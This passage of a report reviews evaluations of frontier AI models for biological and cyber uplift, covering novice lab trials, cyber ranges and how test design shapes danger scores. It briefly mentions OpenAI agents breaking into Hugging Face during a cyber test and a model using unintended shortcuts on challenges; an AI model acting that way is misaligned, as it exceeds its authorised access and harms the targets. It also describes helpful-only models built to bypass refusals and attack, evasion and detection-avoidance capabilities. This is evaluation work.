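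The main result is weak evidence in either direction. Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

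Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that access to AI increased success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The worked example's figure of 1.4 is for a whole project, and the match is a coincidence.) The interval includes some harm, no effect and a doubling. Hong and colleagues put the probability that models help on such a task at about 85%. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift unlikely, but it doesn't show that there was none.

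Other results also suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Partial progress is of little use to someone who needs a finished product, but the eight-week deadline was arbitrary, and some of these people might have finished with more time.

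Participants' abilities also varied more than the averages suggest. People could attempt the virus task only after succeeding at cell culture, so if success at the virus and DNA tasks were independent, multiplying their rates would give the share who completed all three. That would be about 2% of the internet-only group, but 6.6% completed all three. A few capable people succeeded at several difficult tasks, while most succeeded at none of them. Those few matter more to the risk of attacks than the average novice does, and the trial was far too small to show how much models help them.

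The participants had it easier than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a working, stocked laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also had it harder, because they couldn't study outside their four-hour sessions or ask another person for help. It's hard to say which matters more, so the 5% and 7% are not estimates of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

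### Where did the help go?

The table doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, in which models supply the knowledge and novices are limited mainly by their lack of hands-on skill. Cell culture was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. But more than half the novices managed it with only the internet, and the models seemed to help most on this task.

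Assembling DNA went worse, partly because the models often made mistakes in the two things participants needed from them, analysing genetic sequences and recommending specific materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models lacked the necessary knowledge, and a beginner couldn't catch their mistakes. This weakness may be temporary, since Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better on written versions of this kind of problem.

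The participants who had models did try to use them, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images. But those who used the models more weren't more successful at cell culture, and people in both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. YouTube's popularity suggests that one thing the novices lacked was a demonstration, which a text conversation doesn't provide.

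The finished version of the Los Alamos trial gave a more encouraging result for AI, but the statistical evidence was much weaker. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably blurred the difference between the groups. The researchers describe the trial as a pilot that was too small to yield statistically significant results.

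### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

If the help disappears during physical work, novices should gain much more on biology tasks they can do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people and eight sets of tasks. Participants used many of the same models as in Hong and colleagues' trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models are unlikely to explain a difference between the two studies' results.

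Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). In the physical trial, novices' biggest gain was in cell culture, where the odds ratio works out to about 1.8.

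On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for expert virologists. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score. So people with little or no experience of complex experiments could outscore specialists at written troubleshooting, at least when they could consult mid-2025 models. Nearly 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

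The exception was a long virology design task, where novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a meaningful difference. All participants had been given the key scientific paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models less to add, because participants no longer had to find the right information, only read it. The result is shaky because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea that a model helps less when people without one already have the key information.

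Novices missed out on some of the models' help even when the task involved no lab work. On a molecular biology test, novices with access to models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that the best model scored alone. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. This suggests that novices sometimes rejected correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

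Only ten of the study's 57 participants did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. All ten came from non-scientific backgrounds. The other 47 had scientific training and did the longer programming tasks. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice wouldn't have.

Still, the two studies together support the claim that the tasks differ, because novices using similar models improved a great deal on written questions but at most modestly in a laboratory. This is probably because written tests like these consist of hard questions that people struggle to look up, while much of a laboratory procedure depends on ordinary knowledge that a determined beginner can find in a video. The baselines of 5% in the written study and 55% for cell culture in the laboratory study are consistent with this explanation. A model that answers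 the hardest questions well may therefore add little to laboratory work that rarely requires those answers.

### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments overstate how much the need for tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, protects the public. xAI cited an earlier version of this paper in its Grok 4 model card.

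*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, explains that part of the paper's argument is to break what people call tacit knowledge into smaller abilities, many of which a model could describe. A baker's feel for when dough is ready, for instance, might come down to a few signs that a beginner could learn to check. Once someone has put a skill into words, it is no longer tacit, and a model can pass it on.

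Brent and McKelvey give the example of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist with no real scientific training who taught himself from online sources to carry out difficult chemical syntheses and build a bomb. He had to choose between methods and troubleshoot repeatedly. They claim this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations needed to work with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 and reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

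The Breivik case is good evidence that a motivated amateur can acquire practical skills without a teacher. But he did it with the internet, which is the baseline in an uplift trial. If amateurs can already get that far without a model, the danger is greater than people assume, but a model may add less to it. One success also doesn't show how many people tried and failed, and chemistry may not be a good guide to virology. Brent and McKelvey are well placed to recognise good guidance in the conversations with the models, but they didn't give it to a novice to test whether it helped.

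Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues the opposite in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, though she doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as tips that nobody has written down yet. Some of it is unconscious, so even the person who has it doesn't know what to explain, and some is spread across a team, so no one member has all of it. Even perfect instructions need adapting to local equipment and materials, and a novice can't tell whether an AI model's advice on how to adapt them is right.

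Her best example is the Soviet anthrax programme. A production facility in Kazakhstan had professional staff, state resources, and detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, yet took five years to produce the weapon. The staff made progress only when the original scientists came to work alongside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. She adds that producing an agent is only one stage of making a weapon, and that the later stages require different skills.

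The anthrax case shows convincingly that documents aren't enough. But a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions, and the case doesn't show how far that could replace the visiting scientists. The Soviet facility was also trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder than what most people fear from a lone attacker.

The disagreement is largely about how much practical skill a person can learn from words, feedback and repeated attempts. In the physical trial, most novices learned cell culture, a supposedly tacit skill, without a mentor, which supports Brent and McKelvey. The low success rates for the DNA and virus tasks, and the novices' failure to spot the models' mistakes, support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Tacit knowledge looks like a real obstacle but a less dependable one than OpenAI implied when it rated o1, because it varies so much between tasks.

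### Newer models and other hands

The biggest weakness of the laboratory evidence is now its age. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't exist yet. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A single summer's trial can't show whether novices' laboratory performance is improving as fast as the models' exam scores.

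No one has properly tested the prediction that people with laboratory skills gain more from models than people without them. Chan and colleagues think that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that prior experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on practice, so they could only compare beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

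Novices also may not have to do all the physical work themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles pieces of DNA, and the robot succeeded in all three experiments. The task was routine and used a commercial kit, and a person still provided the manufacturer's instructions, photographed the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. In the worked example, though, a reliable robot would make a hands-on step that succeeds 30% of the time closer to a knowledge step, and the 9% ceiling would no longer hold.

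## Why did models sold as expert programmers fail cyberattack tests?

Cyberattacks are a better test than biology of whether the gap between expert answers and dangerous help lasts, because a model can do the work without a novice, and testers can run it dozens of times and check whether it broke in. The leading models of 2025 were not capable attackers, even though OpenAI was selling GPT-5 partly on its programming. This suggests that novices' lack of manual skill isn't the only reason for the gap.

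### Repairing code and attacking a network

At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI advertised a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a fault, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. This is real programming work, but someone else has already noticed the fault, described it and supplied the code.

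An attacker starts with much less information, without a plan of the network or a description of its weakness. The first few ideas may lead nowhere, so the attacker has to plan, use each result to decide what to try next, and recover from mistakes. Knowing how to read and write code helps with many of these steps, but it isn't enough to work out what order to do them in.

Length is a problem in itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model an attack as a chain in which every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply as they did in the five-step laboratory example. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps:

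- 90% success per step: 0.90³² ≈ 3%
- 98% success per step: 0.98³² ≈ 52%
- 90% success per step, with one retry after a failure: 0.99³² ≈ 72%

A model that gets 90% of steps right would look impressive on separate tasks but still fail almost every whole attack. The last line assumes that the model notices each failure and makes a second, independent try, which raises its success rate per step from 90% to 99%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than making fewer of them.

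In this example the model carries out every step, so a novice's manual skill doesn't limit the result as it does in the laboratory example. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model that lacks a skill will probably fail on a second attempt too. But the arithmetic shows how scores on whole attacks could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

### How testers measure hacking ability

The cheapest tests to run are short puzzles, often called "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find hidden text. Each puzzle usually tests one or two skills. CyBench, which xAI used to test Grok 4, contains 40 of these challenges.

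Some testers also have experts rate challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. OpenAI's in-house specialist sorted more than 100 public puzzles into high-school, university and professional levels. These ratings allow a rough comparison with people, which the percentage solved alone doesn't. But they depend on the specialist's judgement, and a puzzle that only a professional could solve may still be short.

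A cyber range comes closest to a real attack because the model has to complete the whole attack, but it is still artificial. The designers may have planted a way through, and there may be no defenders trying to stop the model.

### The results in 2025

The three leading models with safety reports in the second half of 2025 all did better on separate challenges than on whole attacks.

| Model | Separate challenges | Whole attacks |
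|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking), August | 17 of 18 easy, 8 of 14 medium, 0 of 4 hard | 0 of 5 range scenarios unaided |
| Grok 4, August | 43% on CyBench | Below a human professional |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | 11 of 12 in the older hard set | 0 of 13 in the newer set |

OpenAI ran gpt-5-thinking 30 times on each of five cyber range scenarios. It rated four of them "light" and one "medium". The model never succeeded unaided, although a smaller GPT-5 model solved one scenario twice. A model that succeeds in up to about 10% of attempts could still plausibly fail 30 times in a row, so the result doesn't rule out that someone who kept trying would occasionally succeed.

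OpenAI also reran the scenarios after giving the model a rough plan for reaching the goal. With that help, gpt-5-thinking solved two of the light scenarios, though not often. This suggests that planning was part of the problem, but it can't have been all of it, because the model usually failed even with the plan.

The separate challenges came from Pattern Labs, a security company that OpenAI brought in to test GPT-5. The model had 50 turns to solve each one. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would provide limited assistance to a moderately skilled operator, because it couldn't solve the hard challenges. But it did solve 25 of the 36, so it could still provide some assistance. Pattern Labs inferred the uplift from how the model performed alone.

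A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity only if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 did neither, so OpenAI reasonably rated the model below High on the evidence it had.

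Google's results give the clearest comparison between parts of an attack and the whole. Each of the 50 challenges in its older set tests a single task that tends to slow attackers down. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google then worked with the same outside partner on a new set of 13 challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them.

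That zero is unlikely to be bad luck, because Google says it ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. But Google made the new challenges harder as well as longer, so it's unclear from the two scores how much of the drop came from length alone. Google also described the results as preliminary.

xAI's results for Grok 4 fell as the tests came to require more action. The model scored 79% on questions about cybersecurity and 43% on CyBench, where it had to use tools to solve puzzles. Outside testers judged its ability to carry out whole attacks to be below that of a human professional. xAI didn't name those testers or publish their scores, so this last verdict is the hardest to check.

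The advertising for GPT-5 was accurate about a certain kind of programming, but the model did badly at long, poorly defined engineering work that had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI tested it on 20 problems from inside the company, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 scored 2%, the best of any model tested. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two and a quarter hours, with a range of 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

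Calling GPT-5 an expert programmer would therefore have been an exaggeration if "expert" meant someone who can take over a difficult project. Models in 2025 failed cyberattack tests partly because the tests involved long tasks, and only partly because attacking differs from coding. If so, training models to handle longer programming projects would probably also make them better at cyberattacks, whether or not the developer intended it.

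### From below High to Critical

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was advertising coding and cybersecurity skills together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (18 December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2-Codex as the company's "most advanced agentic coding model yet", where "agentic" means that the model carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering. The next sentence listed better performance on long projects and "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities".

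In February 2026, the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5 had fallen short of that level six months earlier. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for ordinary ChatGPT users, became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February as a precaution, so the rating doesn't prove that the model could carry out whole attacks. Stronger evidence came in April from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had built a test range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

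Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also passed an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos was twice as good as the preview. But if all 32 steps were equally hard, reliability per step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% for the success rate to go from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

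Scores on AISI's expert-rated challenges rose less abruptly than results on the range. The news site gentic.news gives scores of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. On the range, no model finished until Mythos Preview, and models have since finished only sometimes. Before Mythos Preview, someone watching only the range might have concluded that the danger was further off than it was.

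The difference between the tasks was therefore real, but it kept leading models below OpenAI's High threshold for only about six months. OpenAI was right that GPT-5 fell below High in August 2025, but by the following spring that verdict was a poor guide to what the leading models could do. The change doesn't seem to be due to a moved threshold, since Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still quote the definitions from OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

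The gap between coding and attacking also didn't disappear all at once. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that its testing suggested the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. It rated one GPT-5.6 model, Sol, as High, which is below Critical, the top level on its scale.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It added that Astra was not involved when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber test in July.

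In September, OpenAI gave Astra its most serious cyber rating, Critical, which none of its earlier models had received. The launch announcement called Astra state of the art in both software engineering and cybersecurity, and advertised a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-5's coding but reported modest results for hacking. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra was restricted to defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems. Android Central also reports that Astra scored only 42.4% on a second test, ExploitGym, so the perfect ExploitBench score doesn't mean it had mastered every kind of exploitation.

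Results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* help show which abilities had changed. Irregular is the new name of Pattern Labs, and it reported average success rates in the same three broad categories it had used for GPT-5:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 49% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 35% | 85% | 100% |
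| Avoiding detection | 51% | 51% | 52% |

The GPT-5 figures may come from a different set of challenges, so they are only roughly comparable to the others. Even so, the last row is surprising, because models went from mediocre to perfect on two categories and barely changed on the third. An attacker who gets in but can't stay hidden may have little time to do damage if the victim is watching. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

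By November, OpenAI was selling a model specifically for security work, which its *GPT-6 Cyber* presents as a tool for finding exploitable weaknesses and developing fixes. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high-severity. Finding flaws in software that people use is better evidence of practical ability than another benchmark score, though experts were directing the model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

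OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, gives both of the general-purpose models it covers a Critical rating, the highest on the scale, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had rated its main models below High.

### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones was arguably an easy target, since its defences were weak and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Its security controls are stronger, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no planted route.

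On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two models had solved the range. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. All three models faced the same range, so a change of test can't explain the improvement.

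The attacks were also cheap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a median run of about 15 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, according to Mathur, so the price fell by about 60% between the two models.

AISI observed both models forming hypotheses, testing them, and adapting to unfamiliar problems. Unlike a well-described programming task, a whole attack requires these abilities, which GPT-5 seems to have lacked. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI hadn't seen a model do original, experimental security research on its own before. AISI regarded the results as a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

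The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. That fits Irregular's finding that avoiding detection was the only category in which models had hardly improved.

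Haigh also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so a model that can't defeat the best-defended organisations could still threaten many others. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It also reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat analyses of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and test models from one starting point outside it and one inside.

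## Was the model tested for danger at its full strength?

AISI regarded its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of what the models could do. The same caution applies to every danger test, because a score depends partly on how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities. If developers ran their models at full strength only for the launch, giving the models better tools, more attempts and more time in the danger tests should raise those scores considerably.

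At least seven things can differ between a launch benchmark and a danger test:

| What differs | How it can lower a danger score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Testers use an earlier or altered version |
| Reasoning effort | The model does less thinking before it answers |
| Tools | The model has no web search or specialist software |
| Harness | The software loses track of earlier work or stops the model early |
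| Number of attempts | A rare success doesn't happen to come up |
| Limits on turns or text | The model runs out of room on a long task |
| Refusals | The model declines a task that it could do |

### Counting the attempts

For GPT-5's cyber tests, OpenAI used a measure called pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the general formula for k attempts is:

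- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and extra attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes gets right. An average success rate of 10% across a set of puzzles could mean that the model has a 10% chance on every puzzle, which gives a pass@12 of 72%. It could also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the puzzles and never solves the rest, in which case pass@12 is still 10%.

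On OpenAI's cyber range, the smaller GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one scenario in two of its 30 runs. A random selection of 12 of those runs has about a 65% chance of including at least one success, so a success rate below 7% gives a score of 65%. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system that can operate a computer, had failed the same scenario in all 16 of its original attempts. It succeeded once when OpenAI ran it 30 times for the GPT-5 card, and OpenAI attributed the difference to the extra attempts.

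Google's rule for Gemini 3 Pro could be even more generous, since one success in 10 to 200 attempts counted as a solution. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would pass about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and about 87% of the time with 200.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a network can usually tell which attempt worked, so they can fail many times if nobody is watching. A novice with 12 different answers to a laboratory question may not know which is right, so pass@12 would exaggerate how much the model helps them. Defenders may also notice repeated attacks, which is partly why OpenAI, in its August 2026 report on its updated GPT-5.6 models, scores one cyber test by how often single attempts succeed.

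### The same model with different scores

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can be enough to make it look PhD-level. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for several models with reasoning on and off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning and 67.7% without it, while the PhD recruits in OpenAI's comparison scored just under 70%. The gap was larger for Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b, which scored 68.2% with reasoning and 53.5% without. But on GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks that require tools, Qwen-3-32b scored lower with reasoning (26.1%) than without it (33.9%).

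A change of harness can matter even more. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. A company could advertise the higher score but run its danger tests with a plainer harness. A plainer harness can't have led to a reassuring verdict on Astra, though, because OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity.

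In at least one case, a better harness pushed a model past the threshold of a danger test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model has to make a piece of AI software run faster, with the threshold set at a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new harness, but less than half that with Anthropic's standard one, which left it below the threshold. Anthropic saw this as a sign that its tools had been the limit more than the model. The test was about automating AI research, not weapons, but cyberattack tests also depend on long stretches of work with code.

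GPT-5's cyber range results may contain a similar problem. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini did better on the ranges than the larger gpt-5-thinking, which solved nothing unaided. The mini's two unaided successes, both on the same scenario, are weak evidence. If the models were equally good and two of their 60 combined runs on that scenario succeeded, both successes would come from the mini about a quarter of the time. The runs with hints are more convincing. With hints, the mini solved one scenario consistently and two others occasionally, and it was the first model to solve the scenario OpenAI had rated medium.

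OpenAI thinks gpt-5-thinking probably did worse than the mini because its attempts were typically shorter. If so, the larger model sometimes stopped before reaching the limit of its ability, and a harness that kept it working might have improved its results. An independent analysis, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, also found a smaller model, OpenAI's o4-mini, slightly better at hacking tasks than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But OpenAI judged that even the mini's results fell short of significant cyber risk, so matching them wouldn't have changed gpt-5-thinking's rating.

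### When the unrestricted version is weaker

Testers use helpful-only models to get around refusals, on the assumption that the model is otherwise the same. SecureBio's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on that assumption:

| SecureBio question set | Standard gpt-5-thinking | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% |
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 37.7% |
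| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% |

The 11-point gap on human pathogens is several times the usual variation between runs. OpenAI's o3 had a similar gap on that test, scoring 58.3% in its standard form and 46.0% in its helpful-only form. The gap may arise because the extra training that removes refusals also damages some of the model's knowledge. The two GPT-5 versions are also dated about two weeks apart, so they may differ in other ways.

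This matters little for the question sets in the table, because the standard model rarely or never refused to answer them, so testers could use its higher score. It matters more for SecureBio's longer tasks, where the standard model refused every prompt. All the evidence about GPT-5's ability on those tasks therefore comes from the helpful-only version. If that version was also weaker at long tasks, nobody measured what the standard model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

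Testing several versions of a model and reporting the highest score can reduce this problem. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6's automated biology tests, which it ran on the final model, earlier snapshots and several helpful-only versions. Trials with people take too long for this, so for those Anthropic used a single helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot.

Google also ran its main biology tests of Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version. This probably didn't distort the results much, since the final version was not significantly better at virology troubleshooting than previous Gemini models.

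### A controlled test of bigger budgets

Comparing results from different system cards can't isolate the effect of elicitation, because the models and tasks usually differ too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by AISI researchers, came closer to isolating it by studying how scores change with the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes during a task. More tokens let a model think for longer, try more things and recover from more mistakes.

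The main experiment gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same harness and instructions on five tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The budgets were between ten and a thousand times larger than typical for such tests. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the record of its work grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right.

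None of those five tests measures danger, but McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's earlier data from two cyber tests. One was a set of 71 hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the other was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million. They plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it had used, which shows roughly what the model would have scored if the testers had stopped it sooner.

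Larger token budgets substantially improved performance on the cyber tests, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets. AISI estimates that the attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and reports that no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who set the limit at 10 million would have reported that every model failed, including Claude Mythos Preview, and might have concluded that none could carry out a whole attack.

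A fixed token limit understates how fast models are improving as well as what they can do. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a limit cuts them off first, and they are also the tasks on which newer models improve most. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubled every 67 to 91 days with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

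AISI has nevertheless used the 2.5-million-token limit for its own published trend. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it does so because the limit keeps results comparable over time, and because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. Those are good reasons when measuring a trend, but they also mean that an official measure of cyber danger deliberately tests models below full strength. Even 100 million tokens may be too few, since AISI found that Mythos Preview's range scores were still rising at that limit.

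AISI had collected the study's cyber data earlier, with a partly different group of models, and always told the models when they had succeeded, so the study can't show how much that feedback contributed to the cyber scores. An attacker would often get the same feedback, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in worked. A model told that it had a small budget might also have worked more efficiently than these runs suggest. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and didn't tailor them to each test, so a determined attacker might get better results from the models.

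### When the danger test is the generous one

The study shows that weak testing can hide danger, but developers' danger tests weren't always weaker than the tests they ran for the launch, at least in the number of attempts allowed. When o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, the result behind its PhD-level reputation, it had one try per question. GPT-5 had 30 tries at each cyber range scenario, with hacking tools installed.

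That comparison makes the danger tests look somewhat better than they should. A model may need only one try at a short exam question, but thirty runs at a long attack may not be enough if each run ends too soon. In Pattern Labs' tests, for example, GPT-5 had only 50 turns per challenge.

OpenAI also ran GPT-5's danger tests with the model set to give longer answers than customers could select at the time. It separately tested GPT-5 on biology in the more expensive "pro" setting, which uses extra computing time to work on a problem in parallel. The published cyber range results don't include that setting, so customers could buy a stronger version of GPT-5 than the one in those results.

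By August 2026, OpenAI was testing its updated GPT-5.6 models for dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. On one set of biology questions, it also reported what the scores would be if every refusal counted as correct. With that adjustment, both models passed the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. The adjusted scores may well overstate the models' knowledge, since a model can refuse a question it would have got wrong.

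OpenAI described maximum reasoning effort in that report as a way to get "an upper bound of capabilities", but later called its evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities". Both can be true because only the first description is about reasoning effort. A model at maximum effort may still do better with another harness, longer runs or additional training. OpenAI had similarly written that GPT-5's cyber results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

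A test that understates a model's capability can still overstate its danger, because it may leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that added AI defenders to simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time without defenders and 0 to 55% of the time with them. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender stopped the attacker from taking over any of 15 machines.

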